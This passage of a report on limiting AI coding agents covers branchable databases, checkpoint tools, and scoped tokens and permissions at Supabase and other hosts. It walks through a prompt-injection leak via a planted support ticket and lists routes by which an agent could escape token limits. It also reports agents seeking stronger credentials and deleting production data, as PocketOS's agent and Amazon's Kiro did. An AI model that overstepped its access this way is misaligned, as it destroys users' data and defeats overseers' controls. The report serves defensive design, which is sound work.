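It is unclear whether agents actually behave as these tests assume. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), the Columbia laboratory's own summary, acknowledges that current production workloads don't fully stress these databases, and that many agents still create a single branch to test a migration, as a person would. It also notes that Neon's documentation describes the cap as a soft limit, which usually means a host will raise it on request. The researchers ran their experiments in March 2026, and hosts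 often change such limits.

The worker threads also never wait for a model. If a coding agent spends a minute reading files and writing code before it uses the database, a branch that takes two seconds instead of a tenth of a second makes the task about 3% longer. The same delay would severely slow a search program that scores a new plan every half second.

### A rerun on MatrixOne

In September 2026, Gou, Zhang and colleagues reported much better results in *Git4Data*. They had added commands for branching, comparing and merging tables to MatrixOne, a database made by the company where most of them work. MatrixOne never changes stored data in place, so a new branch needs only a new list of the files the original uses. Copying a 100 GB table this way took 0.2 seconds and used about 300 KB, while a full copy took nearly two minutes.

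MatrixOne ran a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, on a database of about 47 million rows. Dolt didn't finish the same simulation in two hours. With ten times as much data, MatrixOne took 600 seconds. On the other four workloads, MatrixOne was between 8 and 19 times as fast as Dolt.

These runs used different settings from the Columbia tests. In each of the four, five agents took 20 steps each, so the tree search had 100 steps instead of 1,000. The machine had 64 processor cores and eight times as much memory as Columbia's. Gou and colleagues didn't test Neon, and they used Dolt's MySQL-compatible version instead of DoltgreSQL. The simulation result is still impressive because both databases had to handle a thousand agents on the same data, but another group would need to repeat it before anyone could consider the problem solved.

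Gou and colleagues found that creating branches was no longer the bottleneck for the agents. Most of the remaining time went on work inside the branches, which all competed for the same processors and disks. The database could not favour a promising branch over one that an agent was about to discard.

Merging can also break a rule that each branch obeys, and faster storage can't fix this. MatrixOne detects a conflict when two branches change the same row, but changes to different rows can also be harmful together. Suppose a clinic must always have at least one doctor on call, and only Dr Adams and Dr Baker are on the rota. One agent removes Dr Adams on its branch, and another removes Dr Baker on a second branch. Each branch still has a doctor on call, and the merge finds no conflict because the agents changed different rows, but the merged rota has nobody. Gou and colleagues suggest that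 an agent could review the differences before a merge. The safety of the production database would then depend on a model's judgement again, unless the database also checked the rule.

### Whether a branch is safe and whether it is quick

BranchBench measures speed and capacity. Ang and colleagues describe refused requests, slow queries and missing features, but no change that leaked from a branch into its parent. The results therefore give no reason to doubt that a branch keeps an agent's changes away from production data. They are only weak evidence that it does, because the researchers didn't try to break the isolation. The design of copy-on-write storage is better evidence, because it leaves the parent's data unchanged when a branch is modified.

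The benchmark also had no production traffic on the parent database, and all its branches belonged to a single task. It therefore didn't test whether a hundred busy branches would slow down a live shop, which is a concern where a branch and its parent share storage servers.

Database hosts already seem to allow enough branches for coding agents. A team with ten agents that creates a branch for each task and deletes it afterwards needs ten branches at a time, half of the 20 that Neon allowed in March. Neon did badly on the software development workload because the workers kept nine out of ten branches. But in the Columbia tests, no host could support tree search at full scale.

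Slow branching can make production less safe. If a copy takes ten minutes to create, as Tiger Data's paid forks could in 2025, a hurried developer may instead connect the agent to the shared staging database or even to production.

### Files, processes and caches

A coding agent changes files and running programs as well as the database. Suppose it adds a loyalty column to the customers table on a branch, edits the program to use the column, installs a package, and starts a test server that loads the list of columns into memory. The tests fail, so the agent returns to the earlier branch. The database no longer has the column, but the edited program and the running server still depend on it. The next test fails because of the rollback, and the agent may add the column again to get rid of the error.

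If only the program is copied, two attempts run in separate copies but write to the same database, so each can spoil the other's results. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues argue that a branch must include everything the running session depends on, such as open files, cached information and the database behind each connection. Copying less leaves the parts inconsistent, but copying an entire virtual machine each time is too slow.

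Checkpoint-lite, a tool by Ang and colleagues, records only the files that have changed since the last checkpoint. It saved the file system in 66 milliseconds regardless of size, while saving 2 GB with an ordinary container (an isolated package of a program and its files) took 11.21 seconds. Saving 1 GB of memory and files together took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for Podman, a container program, combined with CRIU, a Linux tool that writes a running process to disk. Ang and colleagues call these results preliminary. At 1.46 seconds per checkpoint, an agent could save its work before every risky command without much delay, but a search with thousands of steps would still spend a long time on checkpoints.

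DAPLab's *checkpoint-lite* (August 2025), the laboratory's first description of the tool, listed only memory and file changes among the things it saves. According to DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), the tool, now called Waypoint, also saves the terminal session, including the current folder, the variables the agent has set and any background jobs. Later commands often depend on these. For example, if an agent has moved into a test folder and a restore returns it to the main one, a command to delete all files in the current folder will delete the main files instead of the test files.

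DAPLab (2026) compared several ways of saving an agent's work on Terminal-Bench. Running the agent 20 times from the beginning and keeping the best attempt solved just under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Tree search with Waypoint reached the same level in under ten minutes and then surpassed it. Tree search with Docker, which restored only the files, did about as well as the 20 separate runs. Podman with CRIU restored files and memory but not the terminal, and it did worse. DAPLab attributes this to slow checkpoints and the missing terminal, which confused the agent, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

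Commercial tools vary in how much they save. Sprites, which hosts working environments for agents, takes copy-on-write checkpoints of the whole environment and tells users to keep their code in Git as well. Replit's checkpoints also include the database. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes a feature that tracks files only when the agent changes them through particular editing tools, so rewinding the files won't restore data if the agent runs a command that empties a database.

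Many of an agent's steps only read a file or list a folder, so saving everything after every step would be wasteful. Daytona describes CRAB, a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that makes a checkpoint only when an action has changed something a recovery would need. CRAB reduced checkpoint traffic by up to 87%, and every recovery in the researchers' tests was correct.

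When an agent's files and database are restored to an earlier point, its conversation history also has to match that point. If an agent makes a mistake at step 12 of 40 and somebody restores only the files and database, the conversation still contains the results of the mistaken steps, and the agent may act on tables that no longer exist. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes AgentRewind, a research system from August 2026 that restores the conversation and the environment to the same point.

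None of these tools can undo what an agent does to an outside service. If a shop keeps its email and payment keys in the database, a branch contains working copies of them. An agent that tests a billing program on the branch could charge real customers and email them receipts. DAPLab is working with the company Veris.ai on ways to handle such services. In the meantime, a developer can replace the live keys in the branch with test keys before the agent starts.

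## Tokens and permissions that limit what an agent can reach, 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis showed that text planted in a Supabase database could lead a connected agent to disclose private data. The agent in their demonstration deleted nothing, and restoring a backup would not have undone the disclosure.

The demonstration used an imaginary support desk whose app stores customers' tickets in a table. An attacker sends a ticket containing instructions meant for an AI assistant. Later, a developer asks Cursor's agent, which reaches the database through Supabase's MCP server, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the attacker's instructions and may follow them. If it does, it copies the contents of a private table into the ticket, where the attacker can read them.

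In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Simon Willison (2025) traces these attacks, known as prompt injection, to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. An agent usually gets all three only when a user connects several MCP servers, but Supabase's server could provide them all by itself.

Row-level security (RLS) did not restrict the agent because it connected under service_role, which bypasses RLS. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denied that MCP bypasses RLS. That is true in the narrow sense that Postgres still enforces every policy, but the policies don't protect a customer whose agent uses an exempt role. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

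Supabase had already tried to make the model more careful by having its server wrap query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them. Its engineers tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with models that detect dangerous text. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it, and advised customers to "never connect AI agents directly to production data". It also admitted that many people who build apps with agents have only a production database, because they develop directly on it.

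### Read-only mode and single-project connections

Supabase's MCP server already had two settings that limit a connection. A user turns them on by adding parameters to the server's URL in the agent's configuration.

In read-only mode, the server runs all SQL as a read-only Postgres user, so Postgres rejects any UPDATE or DROP TABLE the agent sends. According to Supabase, the server also disables the tools that make changes in other ways, such as pausing a project, applying a migration or merging a branch.

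In the hypothetical support desk example, read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing private data into the ticket. But the agent could still have read that data, and it might have had another way to send it out, such as a tool that posts messages or opens web pages. Willison considered the risk enormous even with a read-only connection, and Supabase says prompt injection is its main concern even in that mode.

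The other setting limits the connection to one project and removes the tools that list or create projects. Without it, an agent working on a test project can also reach the production project. The setting would not have helped the support desk, where the tickets and the private table were in the same project.

Supabase recommends both settings, and its dashboard includes them in the address it generates. A user who types the plain address gets neither. The settings also apply only to that connection. An agent that can edit its own configuration file may be able to remove them, and an agent with a command line and a full-access token can bypass the MCP server and call the API directly.

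By October 2026, Supabase was recommending that users connect coding agents to production, but only for monitoring. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) provides prompts for a coding agent to check a live project for error spikes, slow queries and security problems every hour or every day. It recommends a read-only connection limited to one project. This is a large change from Supabase's earlier advice never to connect agents to production, although in May the company had already suggested read-only mode for customers who must connect to real data.

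The new arrangement protects data well against damage but less well against disclosure. A scheduled run can't stop to ask for approval, so the user has to approve its tools in advance. The agent's prompts include instructions to ignore any commands found in logs and query results, but this again relies on the model to comply. Users can also have the agent send its reports elsewhere, such as to an issue tracker. If outsiders can read that tracker, the agent again meets all three of Willison's conditions.

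### Limits attached to the token

A scoped token's limits apply wherever the agent uses it. Scoped tokens did not begin with agents. In April 2024, DigitalOcean (2024) introduced tokens valid only for chosen actions, such as creating a server or updating a firewall. Its earlier tokens gave either read access or read and write access to all of a team's resources.

Until August 2026, Supabase's tokens could do anything their owner's account could. The company then began a limited trial of scoped tokens. These didn't work with the MCP server during the trial, so anyone using a token to connect an agent to that server still needed a full-access one. Supabase's *Changelog* (2026) dates the general release to 6 October and confirms that they now work with the API, the command-line program and the MCP server. The release came nearly thirteen months after Supabase listed token scopes among its plans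 in its reply to General Analysis.

Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and MCP Now Honors Them* (2026) explains the choices a customer makes when creating a token. The token can cover particular projects in one organisation or all projects in selected organisations. For each capability, such as the database, storage or the login service, the customer grants either read access or read and write access. The customer can also set an expiry date up to a year ahead. Nobody can edit the permissions afterwards, so changing them means deleting the token and creating another.

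The MCP server checks the token at every tool call. For example, reading logs requires read access to logs, and pausing a project requires write access to project settings. The tool that runs SQL needs only read access to the database, but unless the token also has write access, queries run read-only and an UPDATE fails.

When the API refuses a request, it returns a list of the missing permissions. A programmer can use the list to create a token with the right permissions, but an agent might instead look for a more powerful token, as PocketOS's agent did when its credentials didn't work.

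Supabase has a separate permission for custom domains, which would have suited the job that PocketOS's token was meant for. Other permissions in Supabase's list cover more than their names suggest:

- Write access to project settings lets an agent pause a project, but it also lets it delete the project through the API.
- Write access to the database configuration includes changing the database password. An agent could set a new password and connect with it to escape the token's limits.
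- Read access to API keys and their secrets reveals the project's secret keys, which can bypass RLS. An agent could therefore use a token with only read permissions to obtain a key that can write.

The last of these is easy to grant by accident because the command that links a folder of code to a Supabase project needs both read permissions. A customer who wants an agent to read one table should not assume that a token is harmless because every permission is marked "read only".

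### The token's scope and the owner's role

A request passes only if the token's scope and its owner's current role both allow it, so a token can't grant more access than its owner has.

Suppose a company has two projects, shop-dev for development and shop-live for production. Dana, one of its programmers, has a role that lets her change anything in shop-dev but only read shop-live. She gives her agent a token that covers both projects, with read and write access to the database and no other permissions.

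| The agent's request | Token's scope | Dana's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rows in shop-dev | Allows it | Allows it | Passes |
| Read rows in shop-live | Allows it | Allows it | Passes |
| Update rows in shop-live | Allows it | Forbids it | Fails |
| Change login settings in shop-dev | Forbids it | Allows it | Fails |

The token's scope is too wide for shop-live, and only Dana's role blocks the third request. According to Firerun, Supabase checks the owner's current role at each request. If Dana's manager promotes her so that she can correct customers' orders, the agent can immediately change shop-live too, even though its token hasn't changed. The same check helps the company when Dana leaves the project, because the token immediately loses access.

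Dana could avoid the problem by giving the agent a token that covers only shop-dev. Someone who works alone and owns both projects has a role that allows everything, so only the token's scope limits the agent.

### How a development token could change production

Until 12 November 2026, an agent whose Supabase token had write permission only for development branches could still change production by merging one.

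Supabase's merge runs the branch's migrations on production and copies over the branch's edge functions, which are small programs that Supabase hosts for the app. It doesn't combine the rows of the two databases. The API used to accept either write permission for a merge. Snap's *Merges a database branch*, which appears to be a rebranded copy of Supabase's API reference, still gives the old rule.

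An agent with a development-only token could therefore have created a branch, added a migration that dropped the orders table, and requested a merge. Supabase would have allowed every step, and production would have lost the table. The permission covered the branch the changes came from, but the merge wrote them to the production database.

Supabase's *Changelog* confirms that merging through the API or the MCP server now requires write permission for production branches. Firerun's *Supabase Branch Merges Now Fail With Development-Only Tokens* (2026) reports that the company announced the requirement four days after it took effect, so some automated jobs were probably already failing. Scoped tokens had worked with the MCP server for 37 days by then, and customers who gave their agents development-only tokens during that time had less protection than they thought.

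The production permission lets its holder reset, restore or delete branches as well as merge them, so a program that only needs to merge gets more power than it should. Firerun reports that Supabase plans a separate permission for merging. Until then, it advises customers to give the production token only to the job that merges, not to agents.

If a person reviews each change before the deployment job runs, the agent can prepare a migration but can't apply it to production. Some teams instead set the job to merge new code automatically. An agent that can submit code to such a team can change production without holding the production token.

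Other branch permissions are less finely divided. According to Databricks' *Manage branches*, a user needs permission to manage the whole project to create, update or delete a branch. An agent that creates its own branches can therefore also delete others. A lesser permission is enough to create databases and roles inside an existing branch, so a company could have its own software create each branch and give the agent only the lesser permission.

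People run into the same problem. On Supabase's forum, Brereton complained that engineers needed production access to work on a branch, because Supabase set people's permissions only for the whole project.

### Credentials that expire

Everyone who connects an agent through Railway's MCP server gets short-lived credentials limited to the projects they approved, without having to turn anything on.

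Short token lifetimes help most with credentials that people lose or forget. If someone finds a one-year token in a log six months after it was created, it will work for another six months, whereas a one-hour token would have expired. Short lifetimes help much less while the agent is working. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a ten-minute token would have allowed the same deletion.

Supabase has used browser login for its hosted MCP server since 2025. Most agents' harnesses can register with the server automatically. In May 2026, customers whose harness couldn't had to register it by hand and, according to Supabase, grant it write access to every available scope.

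Since May 2026, Supabase has also offered temporary access to the database itself without a shared password. Supabase's *Developer Update* (2026) explains that an administrator assigns a user a database role for up to 90 days, and the user connects with a personal access token. Access ends immediately if the administrator removes the user from the project.

Ninety days is a long time for an agent's task, but the named role is an improvement. A programmer whose role can only read two tables can let an agent use that login without enabling it to drop the tables. The feature is a preview that requires Postgres 17 or later, and Supabase leaves it off until an administrator enables it for a project. The old password still works, so an agent that finds a copy has as much access as before.

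### Tiger Data's read-only setting and database roles

Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* describes a read-only setting that can protect all of a customer's databases, only those marked as production, or none. Tiger Data recommends protecting only production databases when working with agents, so that an agent can still experiment freely on development databases.

The setting blocks commands and MCP tools that would change a protected database. It also opens each database session in a read-only mode that can't be turned off during the session, so the server itself rejects any writes. When the setting protects all databases, the agent also can't create, copy or enlarge one, which prevents surprise bills.

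The user has to turn the setting on with a command in Tiger Data's command-line program, and an agent working in the same terminal could probably turn it off with the same command. The recommended value protects a database only if someone has marked that database as production. Otherwise, the agent can change the database freely.

Tiger Data also recommends a separate read-only Postgres role. Postgres enforces the role's limits whether the agent connects through the MCP server, the command-line program or its own script. A new role can log in but can't read any tables until somebody grants it access. If a user forgets to do this, the agent can't do its job, but that is much better than letting it read everything.

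This is the ordinary Postgres protection described at the start, and it is stronger than the setting as long as the agent can't find the administrator's password. Tiger Data also suggests listing the production databases in the project's notes. That may prevent some confusion, but Replit's agent ignored a similar note in 2025.

### Agents that act as an app's customer

So far the agents have worked for programmers. An app's customers now have agents too, and each agent needs access to its own customer's data but not to anyone else's.

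In October 2026, Supabase published a method for connecting customers' agents to an app built on Supabase (Barroso, Richardson and Fletcher, 2026, *Give your Supabase app its own MCP server*). The app's developer adds an MCP server with a tool for each action customers may take. When a customer connects an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT, the server sends the customer to the app's own login page, and a consent page asks the customer to approve the agent. Supabase then issues an access token for that customer, which the agent's harness sends with each tool call. The tool queries the database under the customer's identity, and Postgres applies the row-level security (RLS) policies the developer wrote for the app.

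In one example, a tool lists up to twenty unfinished tasks. Its query selects tasks that aren't done but doesn't filter by customer, so the row-level security (RLS) policy removes everyone else's tasks. If a customer has 3 unfinished tasks in a table that holds 10,000, their agent receives only those 3.

This limits the damage planted instructions can do. If Ravi's agent reads a malicious message, the attacker may obtain Ravi's data or have the agent change it, but the agent can't read another customer's rows. The agent at the imaginary support desk could read every customer's rows because RLS didn't restrict its role.

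Row-level security (RLS) protects data only if its policies are well written, and UpGuard's survey of exposed Supabase databases showed that people often leave RLS off or write the policies badly. Some rules are also hard to express as a policy about rows, such as a requirement that a manager approve large expenses. In that case, Barroso and colleagues advise developers to have the agent's tool call the same function that the app uses to check for approval. If a developer writes a new query for the agent instead, the agent could skip the approval.

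Supabase's sample code uses the customer's identity from the start, so no tool needs a key that bypasses row-level security (RLS). But the developer has to turn off Supabase's built-in token check, because an agent's first request, to find out where to log in, arrives without a token. The sample code checks tokens instead, and a developer who edits it carelessly could remove that check.

In April 2026, Supabase also announced that it would stop making new tables available through its automatic data API unless the developer opted in. The change applied to new projects from 30 May, with all projects to follow on 30 October. An agent that creates a table without writing access policies is now less likely to expose its contents by accident. The new default protects even people who have never heard of row-level security (RLS), because they don't have to find a setting and turn it on.

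### Cloudflare's narrower roles and automatic revocation

Cloudflare, which hosts programs and handles traffic for websites, lets customers limit a role to a single resource. *Securing non-human identities*, by Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley, gives the example of one pool of servers behind a load balancer, which spreads visitors among them. An agent with that role could adjust this pool but not the company's other pools. Supabase's tokens can be limited to certain projects and types of action, but a token that can write to a project's database isn't limited to one of its tables.

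Cloudflare's API enforces these roles, but an administrator has to create and assign them. When an outside application asks for access, Cloudflare shows the user the requested permissions and lets the user choose which accounts to include. Users can later see all the applications they have approved and revoke any application's access. Cloudflare still has an older type of key that gives full access to everything its owner can reach.

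Cloudflare can revoke a leaked token without any action from the customer. New tokens begin with a recognisable prefix and end with a checksum, a few characters that a program can calculate from the rest to tell a real token from a similar string. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, scans each change for these tokens. If it finds one in a public project, it notifies Cloudflare, which revokes the token and emails the owner. If the project is private, GitHub only notifies the customer.

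Automatic revocation of published tokens matters more as agents write more code, because they can copy a token into a file and publish it with the rest of the code. Hutchings and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which counted more than 28 million secrets published on GitHub in a single year and found that AI has made leaks happen five times as fast. GitGuardian sells tools that detect leaks, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Revocation is useful in any case, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a token that hasn't been published.

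### Brokers that keep the credential from the agent

Another approach lets an agent use a credential without seeing it. A credential broker is a service that stores the credential, adds it to the agent's request and sends the request to the host. Scalekit sells a broker that works with Supabase.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by Corvic AI, where they work. The agent's code names a connector, a stored record containing a credential and the address of the service it belongs to. The broker adds the credential only to requests to that address, so a request the agent sends to any other server goes without it.

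In September 2026, researchers ran two experiments with 16 checks in all. In one, the code successfully made a GitHub request that required a login, although the researchers found no credential in the places they searched, including the program's settings and twelve common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result.

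The evidence is thin, as Kenney and colleagues acknowledge. They tested their own company's product a small number of times and didn't check whether an attacker could use redirects to get around the limit on addresses. One connector failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. The key didn't leak, but the failure shows that customers still have to configure each service correctly.

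Kenney and colleagues also estimated how much the broker reduces various threats, scoring each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from one to five. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. For malicious instructions hidden in other text, it fell from 25 to 12, and for a connector with too much access, only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the ranking makes sense because a broker prevents the agent from copying a credential but still carries out whatever requests the credential allows.

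A broker would have helped PocketOS if the broker had kept the token out of the project's files and the agent had no connector for Railway. If the agent had a connector that used the same token, the broker would have forwarded the request to delete the volume. Kenney and colleagues call the method "necessary rather than sufficient". "Necessary" is too strong, since a token that can only read public data needs little protection, but they are right that customers also need narrow permissions, which determine what the agent can do through the broker.

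### Where each limit applies

The table shows which part of the system enforces each limit, and whether a customer gets it without asking.

| Limit | What enforces it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase's read-only mode | The MCP server and Postgres | Only in the address that the dashboard generates |
| Supabase's single-project setting | The MCP server | Only in the address that the dashboard generates |
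| Supabase's scoped tokens | The API and the MCP server | For tokens created in the dashboard, but not for browser login |
| Supabase's temporary database access | Supabase's login check and the Postgres role | No |
| Railway's short-lived tokens | Railway's login and API | Yes, for its MCP server |
| Tiger Data's read-only setting | The command-line program, the MCP server and the database server | No |
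| Tiger Data's read-only role | Postgres | No |
| Supabase's tools for an app's customers | The app's server code and Postgres | The sample code uses the customer's identity, but the developer must write the policies |
| Cloudflare's resource-scoped roles | Cloudflare's API | No |
| Credential brokers | The broker, outside the agent's code | No, the customer has to install one |

All of these limits operate outside the model, so planted text can't make the host or the database ignore them. They differ in how easily an agent can get around them. A Postgres role applies to every session opened under it, while a setting on one MCP connection doesn't stop an agent from finding a password in another folder and using it to connect another way.

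The default settings are weaker than the access controls these products offer. A customer who knows Postgres well could have given an agent a safe role years ago. The people most at risk accept whatever the setup page offers, so a form that creates a scoped token by default probably protects them more than a better setting they have to turn on.

### The broad tokens that remain

Supabase introduced scoped tokens without revoking its full-access ones, which it calls classic or legacy tokens. Those keep working until they expire or somebody deletes them. When Supabase added expiry dates in 2025, it still let customers create tokens that never expire. Customers can also create new full-access tokens, and the November rule on merging doesn't apply to them.

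Logging in to Supabase's command-line program through a browser still creates a broad token. A careful programmer may therefore set up a narrow token for the MCP server but leave a broad one on the same laptop. An agent with a terminal can use either, so even if the MCP server blocks it from pausing the production project, it can use the broad token to delete that project through the API.

The programmer can avoid this by giving the command-line program a scoped token instead, for example through an environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start. Supabase says that this token takes precedence over a saved one. The saved token still exists, however, so an agent that clears the variable may get the broad access back. Deleting the old token from the account is safer.

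Version 3 of the command-line program, released in autumn 2026, makes some accidents less likely by working on a local copy of Supabase by default and requiring confirmation before it changes a hosted project. Automated jobs can't give that confirmation, so Firerun advises their owners to add an option that gives it in advance, but an agent can add the same option.

Replacing the old tokens takes some work. Supabase shows when each token was last used, which helps identify the ones nobody needs. For each of the others, the owner has to work out what the program using it does, create a scoped token, test it and delete the old one. Firerun warns that customers may have to repeat this when a program's needs change, because they can't edit a token's permissions. Personal tokens belong to individual accounts, so a company with forty programmers has forty accounts to check. If one programmer keeps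 an old token on a laptop, an agent there can still reach every project that the programmer can.

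## The dispute over which layer should stop an agent

An agent with a terminal can find a forgotten token and delete a project that nobody asked it to touch. People who write about such cases mostly agree on what happened but not on who should have prevented it. Some want hosts to enforce limits that hold whatever the model does. Others think much of the work has to stay with the agent, because a host can't tell an intended deletion from a mistaken one. After an outage of its own, Amazon blamed an ordinary permissions error. A more cynical view is that hosts redesigned their products to grow their business, and that any safety is a by-product.

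### The case for limits outside the model

Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, argues that an agent's limits have to come from infrastructure, "not from a system prompt" (the model's standing instructions). Alger (2026) reports in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* that some security executives drew the same conclusion from the PocketOS deletion. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, said that instructions don't enforce limits. An agent that can find a token and call a delete function has privileged access, regardless of its instructions.

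Christodorescu and colleagues explain this with an older idea from computer security, the trusted computing base, which is the few parts of a system that must not fail if it is to be secure. Modern processors, for example, can mark a region of memory as data and then never run its contents as a program. Engineers can build other protections on this because it works every time. A language model, however, can give different answers to the same prompt, and nobody can prove that it will always refuse a forbidden request. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences that rely on a model may be impossible.

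Docker also argues that a prompt asking "are you sure?" protects a database because a person stops to read it, whereas an agent can answer yes within milliseconds. A senior engineer with permission to tear down a production service would probably talk to a colleague first. Many older safeguards relied on this hesitation, though nobody had written it down as a requirement.

Limits in infrastructure also protect against threats other than agents. A database role without permission to drop tables prevents a faulty script or someone with a stolen password from dropping them, just as it prevents an agent, and the limit still applies after the customer switches to another model.

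Many of the people who make this case sell products that enforce limits. Keeper Security, for instance, sells tools for managing identities and access. The argument is sound, but their commercial interest is a good reason to check what such products miss.

### What a host doesn't know

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. The permissions an agent needs depend on what its user asks it to do. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access. Nobody could have written that rule before the user made the request, and the right permissions change again if the user then asks for a summary of the issue. Zhang, Su and colleagues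 (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, likewise warn that fixed, hand-written access rules "quickly become inadequate" as an agent's plans change.

Suppose a programmer with twenty test projects tells an agent to delete number 14, but the agent deletes number 15, where a colleague keeps the only copy of a week's work. A token for deleting test projects permits either deletion, and the two requests differ only in the project's identifier. The host has no record of the conversation, so it cannot check which project the programmer meant. Docker argues for limits in infrastructure but describes the same limitation, in which the control plane receives a valid call from a user with sufficient permissions and processes it. Ori Abargil, a researcher at Noma Security, told Alger that security tools must distinguish a valid command from a safe one. In this example, a tool could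 do that only if it had a record of the task.

The agent layer knows the task, so it has to do at least part of the checking. Few people argue that it should do all of it. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, a security company, comes close when she asks how far model makers are obliged to build in guardrails that an agent can't disregard. But she wants these guardrails to be enforceable, and doesn't expect a more obedient model to be enough.

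The host has information that the agent may lack, such as whether a database has answered any queries in the past hour or which services use a volume. PocketOS's agent guessed at this kind of fact. A host could return these facts before it carries out a deletion, and the harness could show them to the user beside the original instruction. That would require changes in both layers, but the user would have much better information for the decision than either layer has alone.

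Zhang and colleagues propose another combination, called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal details and creates a new agent for each task. A filter passes on only the details that the task needs, and a fixed set of rules checks all traffic with the outside. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns an instruction to pay $500 to an attacker. If the task agent has only the travel dates, it has no card number to pay with.

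AgentSandbox uses optimised prompts to work out which details a task needs, so the limit again depends partly on a model. This is still an improvement if the model selects those details before it reads any text from outsiders. Follow-up requests are harder, because by then such text is already in the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that starting afresh is secure but loses the agent's earlier work.

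### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Kiro had decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

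Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customers to contact the company. Amazon said a role had the wrong settings, and that any developer tool or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. It also called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage entirely false, though The Decoder says several employees had confirmed one.

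There is a strong case for Amazon's view, because companies had to limit access to production long before agents existed and the remedies are well known. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, "AI or not". Security executives said much the same about the PocketOS incident. Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio concluded that the agent hadn't gone rogue but had "guessed wrong with root access". If these are ordinary permission failures, customers need to apply existing access rules properly, and hosts have little to redesign.

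TechTarget notes, however, that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. If both the newspaper and the spokesperson are right, the engineer either approved the deletion or had changed the default. Amazon can call either a user error, but the remedies differ. If the engineer approved the deletion, approvals can fail even among the people who make the agent. If the engineer had turned approvals off, Amazon could have prevented the outage by requiring them in production.

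Critics gave more detail than Amazon did. The newsletter Last Week in AWS reports that Kiro used CloudFormation, a tool that builds an environment from a written description, to run a teardown and replacement, and that the affected region was in mainland China. Docker's account includes the engineer's prompt and Kiro's reasoning at each step but gives no source for them, so it is better treated as an illustration. Docker's main objection, which doesn't depend on those details, is that Kiro inherited all of the engineer's permissions by design, and that a person with the same permissions would hardly have torn down a production service to fix a small bug.

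The wrong role made the deletion possible, but it doesn't explain why anyone attempted it. A company may go years without harm from overly broad roles because its engineers rarely try anything so drastic. If agents try it more often, the same roles become more dangerous.

Amazon's later statements and products also move away from its first position. In March 2026, after problems at its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It added that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have" (Fortune, 2026), which puts part of the fault on the infrastructure. Fortune also reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting.

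After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reports that a year later AWS previewed separate identities for agents, which suggests that agents differ from other developer tools. If an agent had its own identity, a host could limit and record its requests separately from those of the engineer who started it, which ordinary bearer tokens don't allow.

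### Safety as a selling point

Evidence for the growth view is easier to find than a named advocate of it. On 1 December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within rules the customer writes. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS is aiming it at companies that are too wary to let agents make important decisions. Many of these companies have a person review each critical step, which some users feel defeats the purpose of automation. AWS is selling Greenlight's limits as a way to use agents more, because the service would let companies remove some of that review.

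In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang and colleagues define the value of automation as its benefits minus its costs. The benefits build up gradually over many successful tasks, but one deleted database can cost more than all of them. Customers therefore judge agents by the worst thing that could happen rather than by their average record. On this account, a host that limits the worst case will also sell more, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

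Growth and safety motives can be told apart where safety would inconvenience customers. Railway chose a delay before deletion partly because a confirmation would have broken customers' scripts, and Supabase left its old full-access tokens working. Both choices fit the view that growth is the motive. But Supabase's new permission for merging probably broke some customers' automated jobs and is unlikely to have won it many new customers. The growth view explains most of the redesign fairly well. It is little help in judging whether the limits work, since a soft delete restores the same data whatever the host's reasons for offering it.

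Greenlight's own claim needs a qualification. A proof can cover every case that a rule describes, which testing cannot, but a rule against deleting production databases protects only those that the system identifies as production. If someone has mislabelled one as a test database, an agent can delete it without breaking the rule.

### What branches and tokens don't contain

To stop an agent's mistakes, infrastructure has to deal with more than deleted tables. Branches and tokens both fail to prevent several kinds of harm.

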